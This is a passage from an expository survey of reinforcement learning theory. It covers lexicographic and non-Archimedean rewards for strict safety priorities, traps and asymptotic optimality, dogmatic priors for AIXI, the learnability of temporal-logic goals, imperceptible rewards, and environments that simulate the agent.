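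The single number ranks all deterministic policies correctly, and since one of them is always optimal, the agent behaves as the designer wants. But no weight makes it rank all randomised policies correctly. Suppose there are two plans with no risk of disaster, one of which earns 50 more than the other, and a third plan that earns another 50 but has a disaster risk of 0.001. With a weight of 60,000, the risky plan scores 10 less than the better safe plan. An agent that follows the risky plan 1% of the time and the better safe plan otherwise therefore loses only 0.1 on average. This mixture scores 49.9 more than the other safe plan, although strict priority ranks it lower because it risks disaster. A higher weight corrects the ranking for more such mixtures, but it stays wrong for those that take the risk rarely enough.

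Large penalties are also hard to learn from. A penalty of 50,000 that occurs with probability 0.001 has a mean of 50 but a standard deviation of about 1,580. An agent would need about 2.5 million episodes to estimate the mean with a standard error of 1. The designer also has to know the smallest safety difference, which depends on the environment and may be much smaller than 0.001.

### Utility without continuity

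The alternative to a large penalty is a reward that encodes the priority directly. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, can still be represented by expected utility, though the utility may be a vector. One compares the expected vectors lexicographically, that is, by the first entry in which they differ. Thus (3, 0) is better than (2, 1,000,000), and (3, 5) is better than (3, 4).

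Shakerinava and colleagues describe a simple case in which a utility with two entries is enough. One outcome, o†, is critically unsafe. Under their Safety First axiom, any lottery with a positive probability of o† is worse than every lottery without it. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. They prove that o† then has utility (−1, 0) and each safe outcome has utility (0, u′), where u′ is an ordinary utility.

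For example, receiving a safe outcome worth 10 for certain has a utility of (0, 10). A gamble with a 0.1% chance of o† and otherwise an outcome worth 100 has an expected utility of (−0.001, 99.9), so the certain 10 is better. If o† has a probability of 0.001 whatever the agent does, the first entries are equal and the agent chooses 100 over 10. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains a similar theorem, which builds on Aumann's work to cover incomplete preferences as well.

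Over a sequence of events, the two entries interact. If e is an event that doesn't end the interaction, τ is the sequence that follows it, and u₁ and u₂ are the two entries, then

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ))

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe. Suppose the agent receives 5 now, and afterwards faces a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of receiving 20, without discounting. The first entry is −0.1 and the second is 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 22.5. Adding the expected rewards would instead give 23. The 5 doesn't count if a disaster follows, because the axiom makes all disasters equally bad, whatever came before.

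Taken literally, the axiom is very demanding. Alexander quotes a survey of preference-based reinforcement learning which says of cancer treatment that "the death of a patient should be avoided at any cost". But patients accept a small risk of death in an operation to replace a painful hip, and most people would think a doctor who ruled out such operations had her priorities wrong. Nearly every action slightly changes the probability of some disaster, so an agent with these preferences would seldom consult its second entry. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives which cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

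An agent that has to estimate probabilities faces the same difficulty even when two policies are equally safe. Its estimates will almost never be exactly equal, so it will choose between the policies based on estimation errors. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm that allows some slack on each objective. The slack makes the method usable, but it also lets the agent give up a little safety for other rewards, which strict priority was supposed to prevent.

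### How many entries the vector needs

Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem as giving a vector with finitely many entries for any set of outcomes, and they use it to prove that memoryless preferences over sequences of events can be represented by a finite vector of rewards. Their statement of the theorem is correct for finitely many outcomes, where the vector needs at most one fewer entry than there are outcomes. But there are infinitely many sequences of events, so a finite number of entries is an additional assumption.

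A machine with a single button provides a counterexample. Suppose someone prefers any chance of two presses, however small, to one certain press, any chance of three presses to two certain ones, and so on. Let x be an infinite number and let n presses have the utility

1 + x + x² + … + xⁿ⁻¹

with 0 for no presses. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. They are also memoryless, since one more press at the start turns a utility of u into 1 + xu, which preserves the order. Each number of presses needs its own level of priority, so a vector with ten entries can represent the preferences for up to ten presses but not for eleven.

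Earlier work on lexicographic utility is more careful here. Fishburn (1971), which derives such utilities directly, treats the finite-dimensional case separately, and *Lexicographic-Order Preservation and Stochastic Dominance* (1995) explicitly assumes that the number of entries is finite and known. The error doesn't affect the result about Safety First, because the axioms limit the vector to two entries. It also disappears if there are finitely many kinds of event and a fixed discount factor γ, as in the axiom of temporal γ-indifference. Every utility is then a discounted sum of finitely many reward vectors, so there can't be more entries than kinds of event.

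### Priorities, constraints and penalties

Shakerinava and colleagues call an MDP with lexicographically compared rewards a lexicographic MDP. They contrast it with a constrained MDP, which sets limits on averages, like the delivery robot's energy budget. In one of their examples, a path-planning robot can save time by crossing a danger zone. The table gives numbers for a similar choice. The penalty columns show the length plus 100 or 2,000 times the risk, so the lowest score is best.

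| Route | Risk | Length | Score with a penalty of 100 | Score with a penalty of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the danger zone | 0.02 | 10 | 12 | 50 |
| Along the edge | 0.005 | 12 | 12.5 | 22 |
| Around it | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A robot that gives safety strict priority goes around. A robot that must choose a single route with a risk of at most 0.01 takes the edge. With a penalty of 100, a robot goes through the danger zone, and with any penalty above 1,600 it goes around. A robot under a constraint that allows no risk also goes around, but only because a riskless route exists. If even the way around had a risk of 0.001, no route would satisfy that constraint, but a robot that gives safety strict priority would still take the safest route.

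The delivery robot's best plan was a random mixture of routes. In a constrained MDP, the best policy may also depend on where the agent is likely to start, because the right choice on one day can depend on what happens on other days. Suppose a robot with the same average budget of 10 units uses 20 units when it takes the fast road at a fork, and 4 units on any day when it takes another road. If it starts near the fork on 10% of days, always taking the fast road there uses 5.6 units on average, which is within the budget. If it starts there on 90% of days, the average is 18.4, so it has to take the slow road at least some of the time.

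Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic MDPs avoid both complications. As in an ordinary MDP, a single deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state. In the proof, they keep only the actions in each state that are best for the vector's first entry, then optimise the second entry over those actions, and so on for the remaining entries. They attribute the difference to the axioms, since constrained MDPs violate both independence and continuity, whereas lexicographic MDPs violate only continuity.

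The theorem assumes that every entry has a discount factor below 1. Safety First requires the first entry's discount factor to be 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the case that motivated the paper. Lowering the factor would change the meaning of safety. With a factor of 0.9, the agent would regard a certain disaster in ten steps as no worse than a 35% chance of one now. The gap looks fixable because, in a finite MDP, an agent that always takes an action with the lowest achievable probability of disaster does achieve that probability, even without discounting.

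Giving up continuity causes more trouble when agents compete. Contrary to a common belief, Fishburn's *On the Foundations of Game Theory* shows that a finite two-player zero-sum game may have no equilibrium if utilities are non-Archimedean. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the second pays the first a main prize if the coins match, plus a bonus if both show heads. The bonus matters only when the chances of winning the main prize are equal, so any equilibrium of the game must also be an equilibrium for the main prize alone. The only such equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. But then the first player can do better by always showing heads, which gives the same chance of the main prize and a better chance of the bonus, so the game has no equilibrium.

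If the main prize is 1 and the bonus is an ordinary 0.01, the game does have an equilibrium where both players show heads about 49.75% of the time. If the bonus is infinitely smaller than the prize, the players would have to deviate from 50% by an infinitely small amount, which is impossible with real-valued probabilities. Alexander mentions real-valued probabilities as another possible obstacle to reinforcement learning.

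### Other number systems

Alexander also considers rewards from number systems that extend the real numbers, such as formal Laurent series. These are sums of powers of a symbol ε, such as 5ε⁻¹ + 2 + 3ε, and can have infinitely many positive powers but only finitely many negative ones. The larger of two series is the one with the larger coefficient at the lowest power where they differ. So ε is smaller than every positive real number and ε⁻¹ is larger than every real number, and a patient's death could have a reward of −ε⁻¹. Laurent series include lexicographic vectors of any fixed length. With x = ε⁻¹, they can also represent the preferences about button presses that vectors of a fixed length cannot.

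Still, nothing in this system is larger than all of ε⁻¹, ε⁻², ε⁻³ and so on, since each series has a lowest power. Alexander proves that Laurent series satisfy a weaker version of the Archimedean property, which applies to infinite sequences of infinitely large improvements. The strength of logical theories doesn't satisfy even this weaker version, so he expects Laurent series to be inadequate for AGI in the same way as real numbers.

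Hyperreal numbers do not have this limit. One can think of a hyperreal number as an endless sequence of real numbers. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2024) explains the comparison of two sequences as an election. Each position votes for the sequence with the larger number there, and a free ultrafilter determines which sets of voters count as majorities. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is larger than every constant sequence, so it represents an infinite number.

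Free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can specify one concretely. When the voters are evenly divided, the result depends on which ultrafilter is chosen. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0, … may be larger or smaller than 0, 1, 0, 1, …, depending on whether the odd or the even positions count as a majority, and either choice is possible. Alexander concludes that hyperreal rewards may help with proofs about agents but will probably never be useful in practice. The difficulty is specific to this construction. Rizza (2015) represents lexicographic orders by utilities in other extensions of the real numbers and obtains almost all of his results without the axiom of choice, the principle used to prove that objects such as free ultrafilters exist without constructing them.

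The surreal numbers, which John Conway discovered while studying games such as Go, contain all the well-known extensions of the real numbers, including the other two. They are built in stages numbered by ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Alexander suggests using only the surreal numbers built at stages numbered by computable ordinals. No program can list all the computable ordinals, so he infers that any particular AGI could handle surreal rewards only up to some stage.

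This inference weakens Alexander's main argument. If every agent faces some environments whose rewards it can't represent, that limit alone doesn't show that an agent lacks general intelligence. He could still argue that real numbers can't represent the rewards of some tasks that people understand, whereas surreal numbers fail only for much more extreme tasks.

All three systems also make the return harder to define. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, the running totals are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. With real numbers, these totals approach 10. In a system with infinitesimals, they never come within an infinitesimal ε of 10, so the usual definition of a limit doesn't give a return. For suitable Laurent series, one can define the return by adding up the coefficients of each power separately, but the theory of reinforcement learning would have to be rebuilt on that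 definition.

The last option is to drop numerical rewards. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns from comparisons between actions or sequences of actions. Alexander thinks this avoids the problem, but it does so only if the agent uses the comparisons directly. A common method instead fits a real-valued reward to the comparisons, and that reward has the same limits as any other real-valued reward.

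| Type of reward | What it can represent | What a program can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | Any ranking of countably many outcomes, but no strict priority between lotteries | Store fractions exactly and use the standard algorithms |
| Vectors of fixed length | A fixed number of strict priorities | Compare entries in order, although estimated ties are unreliable |
| Laurent series | Endlessly many levels of priority, with nothing above all of them | Store and compare series that have finitely many terms |
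| Hyperreal numbers | Levels above an endless series of levels | Very little in general, because nobody can specify the ultrafilter |
| Surreal numbers | Everything in the rows above | Use a computable part, with elaborate symbolic methods |
| Comparisons | Any preference that a judge can state | Learn from them directly or fit a real-valued reward |

### Infinitesimal differences in intelligence

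Alexander and Pedersen apply the same criticism to the measurement of agents. In their example, an agent lives for ever in the Garden of Eden. Its total reward is 1 if it never takes a forbidden action and 0 if it ever does. On every turn, agent A takes the forbidden action with a probability of 0.0001%, and agent B with a probability of 99.999%. Both are certain to take it eventually, so both have an expected reward of 0, although A behaves far better.

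They turn this into a paradox about Legg–Hutter intelligence, a measure proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that adds up an agent's expected rewards in all suitable computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, so simpler environments have more weight. These lengths depend on the universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language. Alexander and Pedersen choose one in which almost every environment has the same length as its mirror image, where all rewards have the opposite sign. Since A and B ignore their rewards, their expected totals in each such pair cancel. The only exception is the Garden of Eden, with a length of 1, and its mirror image, with a length of 2. The intelligence of either agent is therefore (1/2 − 1/4) times its expected reward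 in the Garden, and since that reward is 0, so is the intelligence.

Their solution is to record the weighted sum of expected rewards after each number of turns n and treat the resulting sequence as a hyperreal number. A still has its reward after n turns with probability 0.999999ⁿ, and B with probability 0.00001ⁿ. Both sequences represent positive infinitesimals, and A's is larger. The new measure never differs from the old one by more than an infinitesimal.

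Alexander and Pedersen offer this as evidence that measuring intelligence with complete accuracy may require infinitesimals. The evidence is limited because the paradox depends on a specially designed machine. They conjecture that similar cases exist for more familiar machines but say these are hard to exhibit because the sum is intractable.

The example also doesn't require new numbers. For endless histories, Bowling and colleagues favour a policy that stays ahead from some length onwards. A is ahead of B after every finite number of turns, so this rule ranks A higher using real numbers alone. The original measure rates the two agents equal only because it keeps nothing but the limit of each sequence. Hyperreal numbers become useful when neither agent stays ahead, but the answer may then depend on the choice of ultrafilter.

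## What can no agent learn even when the reward is correct?

An agent may have no reliable way to earn reward even when the reward expresses the designer's goal exactly and reaches the agent at every step. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a place where every step brings a reward of 1, and the right door leads to a place where every step brings 0. In another environment, the doors are swapped. The agent can't leave either place once it enters. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the two places heaven and hell.

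If heaven is worth 1 and hell 0, an agent's values in the two environments add up to 1, just as its chances of success on the two lamp machines did. No agent can therefore guarantee more than half the best value in both environments. A second press solved the problem on the lamp machines, but here the agent learns which environment it is in after one step and cannot use that knowledge to increase its reward.

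The difficulty disappears if the designer can put the agent back in front of the doors, because one trial is then enough. A simulator allows such resets, but the agent then learns about the simulator, and the real doors may be arranged differently.

Weakening the standard may not help either. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. They take a policy and a rival, find a history after which the two act differently, and build an environment that reproduces this history and from then on gives the policy the maximum reward and the rival the minimum. The rival therefore does worse in that environment, even if the policy does nothing.

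### Acting optimally from now on

No agent can avoid every trap, so theorists often judge an agent by how well it uses the options it has left. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes a strongly asymptotically optimal agent as one that, in every computable environment, eventually performs optimally from its position. An agent trapped in hell meets this definition because all its actions are equally good. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, regard this as an apparently unavoidable defect of learning in environments with traps.

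They prove that no agent can meet even this forgiving standard, for any computable discount function. To illustrate the proof, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. An "up" button always gives a reward of 1/2, and a "down" button gives 0. If the agent is about to press down three times in a row, its value is at most about 0.36, compared with 0.5 for always pressing up. A strongly optimal agent can therefore make only finitely many such runs. Let T be a step after which it makes none.

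Suppose we now change the environment so that, after T, the third down in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. The agent receives the same rewards as before, so it behaves as before and never receives more than 1/2 per step. Pressing down continually would have a value of 0.81. The altered environment contains no trap, since this reward always remains available. The agent misses it because it had to stop exploring in the original environment to meet the standard.

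A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to bring its average shortfall down to zero, so it may explore forever at a decreasing rate. Whether such an agent exists depends on the discount function. For a constant discount factor, Lattimore and Hutter construct one for all deterministic computable environments. It goes through a list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step k it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, lasting about log k steps. This gives about 14 bursts and 100 exploratory actions in the first million steps. The bursts never stop, and they eventually become longer than any period over which discounted rewards are significant, so the agent will find any reward that is still significant after discounting.

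"Eventually" can mean very late. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than 44 steps ahead make up less than 1% of the total, but the bursts don't become 44 steps long until about step 10¹⁹.

The construction fails for an agent that looks further ahead as it ages. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), half the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t. An environment can then make a worthwhile prize available only after a run of presses from step t to step 2t. An agent that keeps testing for such prizes spends a fixed share of its time on the tests, and an agent that stops testing may miss a prize. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal with these weights.

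Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal for any discount function. The environment in their proof contains a copy of the agent's program, runs it to predict the agent's action, and gives a reward of 1 only for the other action. They play down the result's practical importance because the world is not usually built to thwart a particular agent, although they note that an environment containing other learning agents might be. The construction doesn't work against an agent that uses true random numbers, and they leave open whether a computable agent with a random number generator could succeed.

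Leike proves that Thompson sampling, which uses randomness in another way, is asymptotically optimal in computable environments that involve chance. A Thompson sampler draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, then draws again. This is consistent with the theorem about strong optimality because only the expected shortfall has to tend to zero, so the agent can keep exploring if it does so with ever smaller probability. Leike obtains a bound on regret only for environments that let the agent recover from its mistakes.

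### A prior over environments

A Bayesian agent can always choose between the two doors. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the environment with heaven on the left, it goes left and expects a value of 0.9. However, it is not guaranteed to reach heaven, since the left door leads to hell in the other environment.

AIXI's prior gives some weight to every computable environment, but Leike and Hutter show that such a prior can still make AIXI follow almost any policy. They take a computable policy, such as doing nothing, and an ordinary prior of this kind. They then move most of the weight to an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. They call the result a dogmatic prior.

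Suppose the threatening environment has a weight of 1/1.01 and the ordinary prior has a weight of 0.01/1.01. Disobeying can be worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, because the agent is 99% sure that it leads to hell. Obeying is worth whatever the ordinary prior predicts, so the agent obeys as long as that value is more than 0.01. Experience never weakens the threat, because the threatening environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions for an obedient agent.

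In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any arm that gives more than a negligible reward.

These contrived-looking priors are hard to exclude in a principled way. One proposal is to require that the prior's programming language and some reference language can each run the other's programs with a short extra program. In the example with 0.01, running the reference language's programs on the dogmatic language takes at most 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the extra program mainly has to describe the reference language and the policy. The requirement would therefore exclude complicated dogmas but not simple ones, and someone would still have to choose the reference language.

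Restricting the environments works better. In MDPs where the agent can always get back to every state, a threat of eternal hell is not credible. If the agent's horizon also grows without limit, Leike and Hutter report, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Another remedy is to force the agent to explore. AIXI isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal, because in some environments it stops exploring, but BayesExp, a variant with extra exploration phases, is weakly asymptotically optimal whatever its prior. However, BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

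### Mistakes that the agent can repair

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) gives a condition, called value stability, under which environments are forgiving enough for one agent to reach the best long-run average reward in all of them. If an agent acts badly for k steps in a value-stable environment and then finds out which environment it is in, it can catch up with an agent that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k, such as √k.

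The main theorem is that for any countable class of value-stable environments, some policy achieves the best average reward in every one. If the environments are deterministic, the agent adopts as its hypothesis the first environment on a list that fits its history, and occasionally tests another in which it could get a higher average reward. If it doesn't get that reward, it crosses that environment off. A test may leave the agent in a bad position, but value stability ensures that it can recover with little loss of reward.

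Every finite MDP in which the agent can always return to every state is value-stable. The environment with the prize behind three downs is also value-stable, because the agent can unlock the prize at any time. The hidden prize therefore prevents an agent from becoming strictly optimal, but not from maximising its average reward.

An agent that can recover from every mistake may still be unable to learn the best policy if recovery is too slow. Suppose button a always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, button b never gives any reward. In each of the others, b gives 2 once the agent has pressed a at least s times and has then pressed b more times in a row than it has pressed a in total. The threshold s differs between these environments. After 1,000 presses of a, the agent needs 1,001 presses of b to test for the higher reward, and if b is worthless, this lowers its average to about 1/2.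 If it keeps testing forever, its average keeps falling back to that level. If it stops, it misses the reward of 2 in environments where s is larger than the number of times it had pressed a by its last test. No policy therefore achieves the best average in every environment of this class. One does if the designer can rule out the environment where b is worthless, because the agent can then safely keep testing until b gives a reward.

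Ryabko and Hutter also require the class of environments to be countable, and have no general condition to replace this one. For every policy that predicts an endless sequence of bits, there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time. No policy can therefore learn every sequence, even though an agent that knows the sequence can predict it easily and a wrong prediction has no lasting effect. The restriction to countable classes is minor in principle, because a countable class can contain every computable environment.

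If recovery is impossible, Ryabko and Hutter show that an agent can still achieve at least the average reward that remains attainable after the worst possible past, under a similar condition on speed. In the two-door example, that average is 0.

The average-reward criterion doesn't limit how long an agent can take to learn, but finite MDPs allow more precise guarantees. Leike cites a regret bound for t steps of roughly dS√(At), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and d is the average number of steps the agent needs to get between the two states that are furthest apart. With 100 states, 4 actions, d = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds the total possible reward after a million steps, but is only about 0.06 per step after a billion. If the MDP has a trap, d is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

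For a video game with millions of pixels, S is so large that the bound is useless even without traps. Designers often use a neural network or another model to generalise across states. Foster and Rakhlin show that learning can take too many samples even if the model can represent the true solution. To do better, one has to assume more about the environment, for example that a few hidden factors determine its transition probabilities.

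### Goals without a deadline

Resets help an agent facing the two doors, but not one that must "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter the fire". Designers can write such goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), and the agent then maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) examine whether an agent can learn these goals to the probably approximately correct (PAC) standard.

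The agent first collects samples, returning to the start whenever it likes, and then commits to a policy. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the policy must be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples must be bounded in terms of only ε, δ, the objective and the numbers of states and actions. The bound can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

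Suppose the agent starts in a state g and has to reach a state h eventually. One action leads to h with probability p, and the other leads with the same probability to a dead end. Otherwise the agent stays in g. Always choosing the right action is certain to succeed however small p is, and always choosing the wrong one is certain to fail. But until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it has no evidence about which action is which, and it sees none in N samples with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. In that case it can only guess, so on one of the two possible arrangements it fails at least half the time. To keep its failure probability below δ, it needs

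N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples, which is roughly proportional to 1/p. Since p can be as small as one likes, no fixed number of samples is enough. The table gives this minimum for δ = 0.1. The last column shows how much the wrong action would lose if the agent instead received a reward of 1 on reaching h, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| p | Samples needed for "eventually reach h" | Discounted return lost by the wrong action |
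|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million | 0.00001 |

With discounting, a transition so rare that the agent is unlikely to notice it also has little effect on the return. But with the temporal-logic goal, the agent can gain or lose the same amount in every row.

Yang and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a temporal-logic formula to this standard if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether the formula is true. "Reach h within 100 steps" is one such formula. For every other formula, there is a sequence of events in which the outcome can still be reversed arbitrarily late, and Yang and colleagues use this sequence to build a pair of environments like the two above. The proof holds even for an agent that can sample any action in any state without travelling there. They also ran several existing algorithms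 on the example, and the number of samples needed for 90% reliability kept growing as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

Two years later, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gave the positive counterpart. It considers any objective that gives each infinite history a score within fixed limits. Such an objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that histories that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the rewards after step 66 add less than 0.01 to the score, so H = 66 is enough for ε = 0.01. No H is enough for "eventually reach h", because a history that has stayed in g for a billion steps can still score either 0 or 1.

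Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, by reducing it to a task that ends after a fixed number of steps. Every computable objective is PAC-learnable too. An objective is computable if a program can approximate its score as closely as desired, reading only finitely many steps for each approximation, so later steps can't change the score by much. Discounted reward machines satisfy these conditions, so a reward can depend on the history and still be learnable. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The theorem guarantees only a finite bound on the number of samples, not the usual polynomial one, so an objective can be learnable in this sense and still need too many samples to learn in practice.

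The positive theorem therefore differs from the negative one in requiring that the distant future count for less and less. A deadline or a discount factor meets this requirement, but the agent then has little or no reason to avoid a fire that it would reach only after a very long time. A designer who wants to keep the original goal can instead declare a minimum transition probability. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, an agent that tries an action 1,000 times will miss any given outcome with probability less than 0.0001. This guarantee depends on the declared minimum being correct. The remaining option is an algorithm that reports how close to optimal its policy is, though it may report only that the policy could be as bad as possible.

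### Rewards that the agent cannot perceive

A correct reward may also never reach the agent. Kosoy, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of Alice in Dominica, who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa and will probably never see the result. Unlike an agent with a corrupted reward signal, she receives no signal at all.

Without further assumptions, such rewards can be impossible to learn even if every mistake can be corrected. Suppose one button switches on a lamp in a sealed room and another switches it off, and the agent should keep the lamp on but doesn't know which button is which. Pressing the other button at the next step would correct any mistake. But the agent observes the same thing whichever button it presses, so it never learns which one turns the lamp on. As in the two-door example, it can't guarantee more than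 half the best value under both hypotheses.

A Bayesian agent could replace the hidden reward with its expected value, which is 1/2 per step if the two hypotheses are equally likely. Kosoy points out that this preserves expected returns but not regret. Every policy has zero regret under the substitute reward, but an agent that knew the wiring would earn 1 per step from the lamp, twice what an agent without that knowledge can expect.

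Kosoy's remedy is to make the reward depend only on differences the agent could in principle detect. Two situations count as the same if every course of action would produce the same observations with the same probabilities in both. The reward must vary continuously with these probabilities, and a lottery between situations must be worth the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that a reward has these properties exactly when some experiment that is certain to end gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the experiment's start. No such experiment exists for a reward that depends on the lamp in the sealed room, but one would exist if the agent could open the door and look.

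Looking may reduce the reward. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers, and opening the shutter to check on the paperclips ruins them. The agent has to look often enough to learn how the levers work, and then mostly leave the shutter closed.

Kosoy's regret bound needs three more assumptions. The experiments must have bounded expected length, the environment must have no traps, and the agent must see a label for the current state, though it need not know what the label means for the reward. For instance, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but has to weigh some to find out whether gold is heavier. The bound applies to regret averaged over a prior, so regret can still be large in environments with low prior probability.

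These assumptions exclude some reasonable goals. A bodyguard robot might have to stop a bullet with its own body. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, every way of being destroyed counts as the same situation and must have the same reward, whether or not the person survived. Destruction is also a trap. One alternative is to require only that the agent be optimal according to its prior, which permits any reward but guarantees nothing about learning in a particular environment. Another is to let the agent consult an advisor who knows where the traps are. Kosoy thinks an agent with this advice could probably learn to sacrifice itself when it should, but offers no proof.

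## Can an agent learn about itself or learn to design other agents?

The obstacles so far (a trap, a hidden prize and a lamp in a sealed room) lie outside the agent. Others arise when an agent has to learn about agents, including itself. People can design learning agents, so if reward is enough to produce every human ability, some reward should be enough to produce the ability to design them. Alexander examines this implication in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, his reply to Silver and colleagues.

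### Rewarding an agent for designing agents

Alexander describes an environment in which a parent agent types the program of a child agent. A function f assigns every agent a number, and the parent's reward is the child's number.

The parent also has to prove that the child is an agent, which means that its program produces an action after every history. Some programs loop forever, and if f tested such a child by running it, the environment would stall and the parent would never receive another reward. The environment can't detect all of these programs by itself because, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It can check a proof mechanically, so the parent has to supply one. As a result, the environment will reject some good children, because some programs produce an action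 after every history even though the parent can't prove that they do.

The environment also fixes the number of keystrokes for each child. Suppose a trivial child takes 20 keystrokes and scores 1, while a good one takes 2,000 and scores 50. A parent that could choose the length would get 0.05 per keystroke from trivial children and 0.025 from good ones, so it would keep producing trivial children. When every child takes the same number of keystrokes, the parent gets more reward from the better one.

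The choice of f is then crucial. Legg–Hutter intelligence is an obvious candidate, but it is uncomputable because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every environment. An average score on a fixed list of tests is computable, but a parent could earn a high reward by writing a child with the answers built in.

Alexander's paper poses a challenge but doesn't prove an impossibility. It doesn't show that no suitable f exists, or that every parent would do badly if one did. Proving impossibility would require a theorem about all reasonable choices of f, but a defender of reward could meet the challenge with one f and one parent that succeeds.

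### Acting differently from one's own program

Alexander's diagonal argument comes closer to an impossibility. Let k be the program of a deterministic agent that chooses between two buttons. The environment runs k on the history so far and gives a reward of 0 if the agent presses the button k chooses, and 1 if it presses the other button. The agent with program k therefore always gets a reward of 0.

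Telling this agent the rule and showing it its own program would not help. If it ran k to find out which button to avoid, that run would start by running k again, and so on forever. It would never press a button, so k would not be an agent.

Another agent can run k, press the other button and earn 1 at every step. The argument therefore shows only that each deterministic, computable agent fails in some environment, which may differ from agent to agent. Lattimore and Hutter used this construction against computable policies.

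An agent that chooses by tossing a coin loses less. If the environment runs k with its own coin tosses, the simulated press differs from the agent's half the time, and the agent averages 1/2 per step. A harsher environment could work out k's probabilities and reward only the less likely button. The agent would then earn at most 1/2 per step, while some other agent could earn 1. The coin tosses must be truly random, because an environment that has k can reproduce any pseudo-random numbers that k generates.

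The environment must also be able to run k. If k needs most of a data centre, so does the environment. AIXI is not computable, so no computable environment can run it. A robot whose choices depend on the noise in its camera is hard to copy exactly, even for someone who has its program. The assumption is most plausible when an opponent has the same software and can see the same inputs.

### Environments that depend on the agent's policy

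The environment above always runs k, regardless of which agent is acting in it. It could instead run a copy of the agent it faces and reward the agent for acting differently from the copy. Every deterministic agent would then earn 0 in this single environment. Since none of them can earn more, all are optimal there and have no regret, so they fail only by an absolute standard.

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines an extended environment as one that can simulate the agent. In one example, the agent sees a button on 25% of turns and gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. On the other turns, its action makes no difference. The environment simulates the agent to determine whether it would have pushed a button had it seen one, and gives −1 if so and 1 if not. An agent that always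 pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages 0.5.

Four standard learning algorithms earned average rewards between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 turns, although pushing at random half the time would average 0. Q-learning, one of the four, estimates the value of each action for each observation, so pushing always looks better when there is a button, and no action seems to matter when there is none. A method that compared the average rewards of whole policies could discover that never pushing is best, so the experiment shows a weakness of particular algorithms.

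Alexander and colleagues propose to measure how self-reflective an agent is by its weighted average reward over all suitable extended environments, a variation on Legg–Hutter intelligence. Unlike Legg–Hutter intelligence, this measure can distinguish agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment. Suppose two agents always press A in ordinary environments, but the second would press B if its history showed that it had already pressed B. That history never occurs in an ordinary environment, but an extended environment can simulate what each agent would do given that history and reward only the first.

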